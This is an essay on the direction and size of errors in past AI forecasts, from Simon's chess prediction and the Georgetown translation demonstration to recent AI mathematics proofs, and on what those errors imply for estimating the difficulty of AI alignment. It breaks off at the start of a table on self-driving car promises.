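# Direction of error in past estimates of how hard AI goals would be, and what it implies for AI safety problems

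## How can estimates of difficulty be wrong in one direction?

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have published predictions about how long it would take to reach their goals, such as building a machine that plays championship chess, translates a scientific text, drives a car or proves a theorem that mathematicians care about. Enough of the predicted dates have passed, and enough goals have been reached early, to compare the predictions with the outcomes. The comparison is useful because nobody knows how hard it is to solve alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and people who try to guess often rely on how earlier AI goals turned out.

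There are two opposite views of this history. The older one is that AI is always overhyped. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter noticed that a computer chess champion always seemed to be another ten years off, and he coined a joking law: things take longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, had encountered a serious version of this view, that repeated hype in the past is a reason to expect current projections to be too optimistic as well. Some recent evidence supports this view. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running scorecard of the most prominent public predictions, listed four misses among five settled forecasts in September 2026. One of the misses was a promise of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

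Writers in the other tradition argue that forecasters keep underestimating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everybody had expected slower progress. The most striking cases are in mathematics, where djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes dozens of open problems solved within a few months by AI systems or by people relying heavily on them. Insiders also underestimated AI. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on six famous unsolved problems, and a week later the company published a proof for one of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

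Real cases support both traditions. But a word like "overhyped" doesn't indicate how large the error was, and counting misses is hardly better, since a goal reached three months late counts the same as one reached thirty years late.

### The error ratio

A more useful measure is the error ratio, which is the time a goal took divided by the time predicted for it, both counted from the date of the forecast. The ratio is 1 if the forecast was perfect, above 1 if the goal was reached later than predicted, and below 1 if it was reached earlier.

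Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He later confirmed the date by email (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*). It took forty years instead of ten, which gives an error ratio of 4. Simon also said the forecast was off by a factor of 4, according to the encyclopedia note *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

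In the second example, researchers instead overestimated the difficulty. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers about famous unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. Their median estimate, as Todd reports it, was that AI would not solve one until about 2054. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) dates the first AI solution to 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came with a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that on 20 November the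 mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with Anthropic's model Claude. The two proofs came 21 and 23 months after the survey, compared with a predicted wait of about 29 years. The error ratio is therefore about 1/17 for the first proof and 1/15 for the second, and 1/15 is close enough as a round figure.

Chess came 30 years late and the mathematics about 28 years early, so the two errors are similar in size when measured in years, but Simon was wrong by a factor of 4 and the survey by a factor of 15. An error in years can't be interpreted without knowing how far ahead the forecaster was looking, because thirty years is a large error for a ten-year forecast and a small one for a three-hundred-year forecast. A ten-year forecast can also be too long by at most ten years but too short by any number of years, so the average error in years will be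 skewed towards lateness even for forecasters whose errors balance as ratios.

Ratios of actual to predicted time are lopsided because goals reached early all fall between 0 and 1, while goals reached late can fall anywhere above 1. Logarithms correct this. In base 2, an exact forecast scores 0, chess scores +2 (it took four times as long as predicted), and the mathematics problem scores about −4 (it took about a sixteenth of the predicted time). The choice of scale changes the result. Averaged in years, the forecasts are roughly right, with the goals reached a year late. The average ratio suggests that goals take twice as long as predicted, while the average logarithm, about −1, suggests that they take half as long. Two cases are far too few for a serious average, but only the logarithmic scale counts "four times too long" and "four times too short" as errors of the same size.

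Some forecasters have long thought in ratios. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Muehlhauser quotes, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. Todd learned to do this later, after failing to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which people score AI systems) can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

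An error ratio applies to one forecast, with a particular author, date and wording, so one goal may have several. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a similar question about Millennium problems, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and their median answer was December 2035. That was about 11 years away, so the September proof would give a ratio near 1/6. Strictly, the proof does not settle the question, because the wording also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Tetlock, Karger and colleagues (2025) asked a looser question, whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving it, and the median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040. Goals in mathematics are not always reached earlier than forecast. Simon and Allen Newell's list of ten-year predictions, reprinted in *Simon and Newell's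 classic AI predictions*, also said that a computer would prove an important new theorem, but none had done so by the end of 1967.

### Bias, spread and goals that nobody has reached

Estimates are biased if their errors lean one way. The claims that AI is always overhyped and that people always underestimate it are both claims about bias. Spread is the size of the errors, whichever way they point. One can measure bias and spread from a list of error ratios by taking the logarithm of each ratio. The average of the logarithms measures the bias, and their typical distance from that average measures the spread.

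Bias and spread need different remedies. If every goal in a field took about twice as long as forecasters expected, the bias would be large and the spread small, and forecasters could correct the next estimate by doubling it. If half the goals took eight times as long as predicted and the other half took an eighth as long, the base-2 logarithms of the errors would be +3 and −3, so the bias would be zero. No multiplier would help, and forecasters could only give a much wider range. Famous errors in both directions could result from spread with no bias or from a bias that changed direction at some point since 1957, and the cases alone are not enough to tell which.

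Different groups of forecasters may also have different biases at the same time. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months, an error ratio between 1 and 3. Superforecasters erred in the other direction over the same period, and by more than the AI experts did. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, mostly on geopolitical events, but their skill seems not to have carried over well to AI.

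For goals that nobody has reached yet, we know only the minimum time they will take, and statisticians call such cases censored. In 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every human intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. That was 24 years away. As of 2026, 56 years have passed without one, so the error ratio is at least 2.3 and grows every year. Leaving out such cases because their final error is unknown would make the early forecasters look more accurate than they were.

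Recent forecasts have the opposite distortion. Suppose the researchers surveyed in December 2024 had predicted that a hundred goals would be reached in 2054. Any goal with a final ratio by 2026 would have been reached early, because no goal can be counted as late before 2054. Recent long-range forecasts that have already been settled will therefore suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress, whatever their actual bias.

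### Calendar time and effort

All of this concerns how long a goal takes, which depends on both how much work it needs and how fast people do that work. Suppose a goal needs 30 years of work at the pace when the forecast is made, but effort, meaning researchers, money and computing power together, doubles every year. After T years, the field has done (2^T − 1)/ln 2 years' worth of work at the original pace, which reaches 30 when T is about 4.4. A forecaster who judged the difficulty perfectly but assumed a steady pace would predict 30 years, giving an error ratio of about 1/7.

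Growth of this kind also hides mistakes about difficulty. If the goal really needed 60 years of work, twice as much, it would arrive after 5.4 years, only one year later. Someone who foresaw the growth but misjudged the difficulty by a factor of two would still have a respectable ratio of 1.2. When effort is growing fast, the date a goal is reached is therefore weak evidence of how hard it was. When funding collapses, as it did for machine translation in the United States after a critical report in 1966, the goal is delayed even if everyone judged its difficulty correctly.

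The Navier–Stokes proof shows how much the two quantities can differ. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the agents worked on it for about 88 hours. The Pioneer also reports that the effort took as many as 10,000 agents at once, about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text) and millions of dollars of computing. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would make 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The actual total was lower because the run began with roughly 100 agents. Nobody knows how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's. Still, the researchers who said 2054 may have been less wrong about the difficulty of such problems than about how much effort would soon be available, and we can't tell from a ratio of 1/15 how much each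 mistake contributed.

The chess forecast has the same ambiguity. In a compilation of his remarks that Vox (2003) reposted in *Article*, Simon attributed the delay to hardware, saying the machines of the 1950s were too slow. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, but speed only partly explains its success. Its speed only doubled between its 1996 and 1997 matches against Kasparov, and Simon and Toshinori Munakata, in their half of the article by Seirawan and colleagues, credited most of its improvement to better chess knowledge. The usual inference, that a late goal was harder than people thought and an early one easier, is safe only to the extent that effort arrived at the pace they expected.

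### Borrowed expectations

How much work alignment needs is already a fact, at least for a given kind of AI system, but nobody knows the amount, so people can only guess at it. Similarly, the Riemann hypothesis was as hard in December 2024 as it was in November 2026, even though the tools and the effort had changed.

Such a guess is a difficulty prior, a probability distribution over how much work a problem needs, held before seeing detailed evidence about that problem. The distribution can be very wide. In 1977 John McCarthy, another of AI's founders, thought the conceptual breakthroughs the field still lacked would take between 5 and 500 years. He also estimated the effort required as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

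When people lack detailed evidence, they usually base their prior on a reference class, the set of past cases they use to judge a new one. Muehlhauser studied old forecasts for this purpose when Open Philanthropy was investigating the risks of advanced AI. He asked whether people should adjust their current views of when advanced AI will arrive to correct for patterns in earlier predictions. One can ask the same question about AI safety problems, which are research problems, such as alignment, whose solution would make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm.

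The answer depends heavily on which past cases are included in the reference class. Suppose a researcher expects alignment to take ten years. Correcting that estimate by the chess ratio raises it to forty years, long enough for developers to build and sell many generations of systems that nobody knows how to make reliable. The estimate falls to eight months if the researcher uses the mathematics ratio instead. If the class includes both cases, the researcher has little reason to move the estimate in either direction, but a strong reason to widen the range around it so that it runs from eight months to forty years.

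## What did the founders of AI predict in 1956 and 1966?

People who argue that researchers underestimate hard problems rely heavily on two stories from AI's early years, but the surviving plans for both summer projects are more modest than the stories. In the first story, ten scientists meet at Dartmouth College in 1956 and expect to solve machine intelligence in a summer. In the second, Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asks some students in 1966 to solve computer vision before the autumn. If both stories were accurate, the error ratios would be in the hundreds, compared with 4 for Simon's chess forecast.

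### Two months and ten men

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to work for two months. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected the summer to produce "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems", but they did not offer to solve any of them or give a year by which any would be solved.

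Their notes on the seven research topics are tentative too. On language, they admitted that nobody had formulated the central idea very precisely or worked out examples. They said neural networks needed "more theoretical work". They also suggested that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some randomness, but called this idea "clearly incomplete".

The meeting gave the field its name and started research in many of its branches, but the most influential early program, the Logic Theorist, was developed elsewhere. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation to search for proofs of mathematical theorems. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, the programming methods behind it led to the General Problem Solver, which set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade. Whether the forecast of a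 significant advance at Dartmouth that summer came true depends on whether founding a field counts as one.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the Dartmouth proposal as one of its five case studies. Stuart Armstrong wrote in *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* that he had known the proposal only for its "absurd optimism", but was impressed when he read the full text. *AI prediction case study 1*, the version of the study that the three posted online, suggests that these careful organizers were too confident because they trusted their own record. They had repeatedly taken a complicated problem, built a simple model of it, and improved the model until they had a useful insight or a working machine. Intelligence looked like another problem of the same kind. Computers could already do mathematics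 that only impressive humans had managed before, and nobody yet had reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

The case study also lists reasons for doubt that were available in 1955. Philosophers had long pointed out how subtle the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701, which one of the organizers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. Anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

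Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the predictions were very wrong, because every task in the proposal turned out much harder than the organizers had claimed. That seems to me too hasty a judgment of the proposal's text, though it may be fair to the optimism behind it.

An organizer who privately expected machine translation to take fifty years could have signed the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, so its undated remark about difficulty is better evidence of what the organizers expected. They conceded that existing computers might be too small and slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was that people could not yet write programs that made full use of those computers. Today's fluent language systems typically run on machines with tens of millions of times the memory of the IBM 701, a computer of that period.

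One reader of the online version thought the proposal, which had a scope, a staff and a schedule, was closer to a project estimate than to a long-range forecast. People often fit such estimates to the deadline and the budget. The two-month schedule may reflect the length of a university summer more than anyone's view of how hard it would be to build intelligence.

### The Summer Vision Project

The xkcd comic *Tasks* presents the popular version of the 1966 story, in which Minsky gave a couple of undergraduates a summer to make a computer identify the objects in a camera's view. He expected them to finish, but half a century later people were still working on it.

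Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert wrote the actual plan, *The Summer Vision Project* (1966). He wanted the summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system", and he chose the task partly because people could work on parts of it separately. He divided the work among eleven named people and made one of them, the undergraduate Gerald Sussman, coordinator of the meetings.

The programs were to start from the brightness of each point, measured through color filters, and join neighboring points with similar surfaces into regions. They would then sort the regions into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", trace each outline, and cut it into straight and curved segments. To find a cylinder, for example, a program would look for one smooth convex face next to a face with four edges, two straight and two curved, with opposite edges parallel. The final goal was to name objects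 by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones.

Papert set easy subgoals first. In July the programs were to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a uniform surface on each face and a plain background. In August they were to handle objects with patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette pack or a battery, against more complex backgrounds, and then objects such as tools and cups. He gave no date for the final goal, although he assigned three people to object identification.

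Part of the July task was not new, since Larry Roberts had written an MIT thesis on machine perception of three-dimensional solids in 1963. It is hard to establish how far the group got by September. Leslie Lamport, later a famous computer scientist, wrote some of the code, and in a note on his memo *Summer Vision Programs* (1966) he calls it "of no technical interest" and says he doesn't remember writing it. Three years later the MIT group was still working on visual scenes, and warned in its *1968–1969 Progress Report* that a project of this sort has a time constant of more than a year.

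Minsky recalled in Electronic Design's *Marvin Minsky AI robotics and any field stand alone stand apart* that by about 1970 the group had a robot that could recognize a structure of wooden blocks and build a copy. Donald Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reports that by late 1972 his Edinburgh laboratory had programs that could identify a limited set of objects by their appearance. This comes close to Papert's final goal, though with a small vocabulary.

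Vision in ordinary surroundings took far longer. McCarthy wrote in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) that useful industrial vision was probably within reach, but that no development program could be guaranteed to reach human or even primate ability. In 2012 a neural network won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Programs in the contest sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and by 2015 the best ones made fewer errors on that test than a person who had practiced it.

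The error ratio therefore depends on how one interprets Papert's goal. His memo was dated 55 days before the end of August. If the Edinburgh programs count as success, the work took about six years and the ratio is about 40. If success means naming everyday objects in ordinary photographs, it took until 2012 and the ratio is about 300. Papert's examples fit the smaller goal much better. Even a ratio of 40 is harsh, because it is based on an end-of-summer deadline that he did not set for that goal.

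Minsky rejected the legend. A former student remembers him telling a class that the group had not been so naive, that the memo described one specific early project, and that he had put Sussman in charge because he wanted a fresh perspective. Such memories deserve suspicion, and Armstrong and his co-authors advise judging forecasters only by what they wrote at the time. Here, the wording of the memo supports Minsky's account.

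Still, Papert scheduled weeks for a step that took years, and Michie had a good explanation. He wrote that every adult is a grandmaster at seeing and handling things after a lifetime of unnoticed practice, and so mistakes what feels simple for what is simple. He called research in robotics "a swift and certain cure" for this mistake.

### Simon's four predictions

Simon did give dates, in four ten-year predictions he wrote with Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the speech in which he presented them. His evidence was a handful of working programs. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another played a fair game of checkers, a third designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and a computer in Illinois composed counterpoint. Simon warned his audience that such examples were "still very few",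 but he extrapolated from them.

Chess and the theorem both came later than predicted, and the ratio for the theorem depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. If that proof counts, the ratio is 3.9; if only the Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 does, it is 6.9.

The third prediction was that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. There is no agreed test for this. A competent judge had already told Simon that the Illinois pieces were interesting, and in 1997 a concert audience in Oregon mistook a program's imitation of Bach for Bach's own work, but neither shows what critics in general would accept. Simon also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Most psychologists never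 adopted this practice, but the prediction was about the customs of a profession and has little to do with how hard an AI goal is.

Some people doubted the chess forecast immediately. In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess programmer recalled reading about the program behind it and laughing, knowing "too much about chess". Simon never recanted. In his 1998 email to Rapaport, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons, adding that some people never seem to learn.

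In 1960 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be technologically capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people read too much into this sentence, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But a worker can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine's lead is greater in other jobs. Simon's qualification therefore makes his forecast about employment cautious, but not his forecast about capability, which after 66 years has an error ratio of at least 3.3.

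### Good, Minsky and *Life* magazine

I. J. Good's published estimates changed over time. In 1962 he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then follow at many times the expense, and a baby Newton's for only a little more. He guessed that the resulting explosion in science would come in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century, and in 1970 he settled on about 1994. Over those eight years, his central date slipped by 16 years. The goal has still not been reached, so the error ratio for his 1962 guess is already at least 4.

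Minsky's predictions were vaguer. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime, but he died in 2016, before any had. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 30 years, that meant about 1997. Arguably this has now come true, since AI systems prove famous theorems, and the ratio of actual to predicted time would then be about 2.

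Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Darrach reported that other researchers found this a little wishful and suggested 15 years.

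Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser collected further reasons to doubt it. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that many of the quotations in Darrach's article were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach had described the robot hurrying from office to office although the team never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that at the time he had actually shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range in print before 1981, though McCarthy was giving a similar one by 1972. The quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast.

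### What other computer scientists expected

Simon, Good and Minsky were unusually willing to publish. A better guide to ordinary opinion is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which Michie reported. It asked how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post Armstrong wrote for Kaj Sotala, gives the counts for the 63 who answered:

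| Years until human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Only 27% of respondents expected success within 20 years, while about 42%, by Muehlhauser's figures, expected it to take more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, which gives a date of 2022. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was longer than the median in almost all later surveys. If human-level AI is still unfinished at the end of 2026, the error ratio for the median answer will be only about 1.1. It would be 1.2 if the goal were reached in 2032.

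The poll's answer options were coarse, and Grace points out that people who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself. The poll also took place 16 years after Dartmouth, when researchers had seen plenty of disappointment, so it can't show what they would have answered in 1957. But its 63 answers far outnumber the eleven other pre-1980 predictions that Grace could find in a large collection. She argues that if the two groups disagree, the people who published predictions are the outliers.

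Early researchers may have been even more cautious than their published forecasts suggest. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of human-level AI, and he suspects that skeptics had less reason to write one. Claude Shannon, another Dartmouth organizer, thought in 1963 that really good machine translation would need some grasp of meaning and might take "some time and significant innovation". He expected nothing spectacular from neural networks for a decade or two. But he also wrote that predictions are usually too conservative, because people extrapolate along straight lines while technology grows exponentially.

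### How much underestimation remains

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. The dated forecasts support him. Simon's predictions about chess, theorems and human work, Good's guesses, and Minsky's forecast of one generation all came true late or remain unfulfilled, mostly missing their timelines by factors of about 2 to 7. The bias is consistent, but the forecasts come from three men with similar outlooks, and Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon's group shared his optimism, so counting each forecast as an independent case would overstate the evidence.

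The founders' missed dates are only weak evidence that they misjudged the difficulty, but their reasons for the predictions are more direct evidence. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever worked out the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. No general intelligence followed Deep Blue's victory, and more funding would not have made the belief true.

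At least one outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, saw the problem early. He attacked the field's methods in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but found that Dreyfus was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He doubts he would have been sure of this at the time, when the experts were dismissing Dreyfus's arguments.

The founders' record gives someone choosing a reference class reason to multiply a bold pioneer's estimate by perhaps two to four. It gives much less reason to increase the estimate of an ordinary researcher who has already seen 16 years of disappointing progress in the field. The summer projects of 1956 and 1966 give almost no reason to multiply any estimate by hundreds.

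## Why did machine translation and self-driving cars take so long?

Simon based his forecasts on programs that told letters apart or played a fair game of checkers, which was far from what he predicted machines would do. The people who promised machine translation in the 1950s and self-driving cars in the 2010s seemed to have better evidence, because they had already seen machines translate and drive. Both technologies still took longer than promised, partly because those demonstrations were also far from what was being predicted.

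### Sixty sentences in New York

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated Russian sentences into English in front of journalists. IBM had collaborated on the project with Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a skeptic, but left convinced that researchers would learn more from a small experiment than from further theory.

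The machine, an IBM 701, held 250 vocabulary items and six rules. Hutchins reconstructs how they worked in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Each Russian item, which could be a whole word, a stem or an ending, had at most two English equivalents and a few code numbers. The codes determined which rule the program applied and what it looked for in the neighboring items. For example, the stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the ending that followed, and the code on the ending *-a* selected "angle". Another rule reversed two words, so the Russian for "general major" became "major general".

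The demonstration covered just over 60 sentences. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes", and a dozen or so were of more general interest. The Georgetown linguist Paul Garvin fitted the dictionary and rules closely to these sentences, none of which contained a negation, a question or a subordinate clause. Hutchins thinks a larger dictionary would have let the program translate many more chemistry sentences with the same few patterns, but the entries for the general sentences were made just for the demonstration and led to nothing further.

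Dostert was modest about the machine, comparing it to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk and saying that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that 100 might do for scientific and technical literature in general. He therefore expected a vocabulary 80 times larger to need only about 17 times as many rules.

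The demonstration brought in research money, starting with about $400,000 that the Central Intelligence Agency sent through the National Science Foundation. The Georgetown group studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it.

### The box in the pen

The best argument that translation would be hard came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had appointed in 1951 as the field's first researcher. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes a little boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this pen is a playpen, not a writing instrument. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out.

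The usual answer at the time was to give the program more context. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched much of the research, argued that a word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. The story doesn't say how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Readers supply that knowledge themselves, so a machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". The machine would also have to infer facts it had not stored. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

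He conceded that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they turned up occasionally, anyone who wanted translations as good as a qualified translator's would have to pay a human editor to check everything.

Bar-Hillel also explained why his colleagues felt so close to success. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only about 80 renderings remain, and the job looks nearly finished. He thought this was an illusion and called it the "80% fallacy", a phrase he borrowed from earlier writers. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few percent to stay out of reach always.

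Bar-Hillel recommended combining machines with human editors. A heading in his *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes commercial translation of this partly mechanized kind as attainable in the near future. Two years later he was more pessimistic, writing that fully automatic translation, even of scientific material, "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators (Bar-Hillel, 1962). He was right about the obstacle, but this forecast was also wrong, in the opposite direction from Dostert's.

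### What ALPAC found

By the mid-1960s the United States government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966), which was asked to judge the results, concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It defined machine translation as useful output without human editing. The Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, but it had to hire editors, and the result took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

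The committee printed samples from four systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. The Russian for "guinea pigs" is literally "little sea pigs", and one program, essentially Georgetown's, translated it as "the maritime piglets". ALPAC invited readers to compare these samples with the 1954 sentences, which were ten years older but more readable. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging". In a reading test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

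ALPAC thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely and saw no pressing need for one, but it did not call the goal impossible, and it wanted basic research on language to continue. The linguist Victor Yngve told the committee that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible, and that it was anybody's guess how soon. The public took away a harsher message. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and interest in machine translation became almost shameful.

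### From rules to networks

Progress came when researchers stopped writing the rules by hand. In the late 1980s Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM used a computer to count which words and phrases corresponded in the English and French versions of the Canadian parliament's proceedings. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program searched for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). The first factor is the probability of the English sentence, estimated from English text, and it favors natural English. The second is the probability of the French given that English, estimated from the paired sentences, and it favors an accurate match. Linguists no longer had to write a rule for when *ugl-* means coal. But statistical systems mostly relied on short runs of words, so they could translate Bar-Hillel's "pen" correctly only if a nearby word indicated its meaning.

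From about 2014, researchers trained neural networks to take in a whole sentence and produce its translation word by word. Google moved its public translation service to this method in 2016. A year later, Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that they first tested on translation and that now underlies large language models. These models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text, including a good deal of everyday knowledge such as the sizes of boxes and playpens. This is the closest anyone has come to Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, but nobody had to write the entries, whereas he had considered only knowledge that people would deliberately put into the machine.

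### How good is machine translation now?

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual contest in which people rate translations by computer systems and by professionals. *REBEAL* (2026) compares the rankings over several years. Human translations came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth in 2024.

The organizers then chose harder texts. Even so, the human translation reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. The leading systems still had trouble with nonstandard writing, specialized terms and grammatical gender.

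Beating the human entry is a weaker achievement than it sounds, because human entries vary widely in quality. *REBEAL* finds that the share of their passages with at least one marked error ranges from 19% to 87%, depending on the language pair and year. A translation can also be better in one respect and worse in another. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found 2024-generation systems more accurate than the human translation but less fluent. Overall, it could not distinguish the human translation from those of the two best systems in quality.

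Annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems in the 2026 contest and graded 49% of the errors as major (*In the Blind*, 2026). These figures include weak systems, since WMT (2026) had planned to have people rate nearly every entry. An automatic scorer described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave its best average rank, 1.3, to machine translations that humans had edited. Translations that humans wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The scorer may favor translations that stay close to the structure of the original, so human judges need to confirm the ranking. Still, the top-ranked arrangement, in which humans edit machine output, is the one Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960, and it had cost Georgetown more than it saved.

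Machine translation still fails in rare cases. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples in 109 languages that leading systems mistranslate. One is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated it into Czech using a word for female nurses. A human reader can tell from the record that the nurses are men, much as a reader of Bar-Hillel's story can tell that the pen is a playpen.

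The best of 29 models passed about 42% of the examples in the main test set. That score does not measure everyday quality, because contributors could submit an example only if nearly all the systems they tried had failed on it. In a second experiment, Zouhar and colleagues told the models what to watch for in each example, and the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. When the models had to write their own warnings first, it rose only to 13%. The models could usually produce the right translation once warned, but they did not notice the trap in the sentence on their own.

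### Promises about driving

By August 2012 Google's experimental cars had driven about 300,000 miles with a person ready to take over. The next month, at the signing of a California law on self-driving cars, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Other companies soon made their own promises.

| Date | Who | Promise | Outcome |
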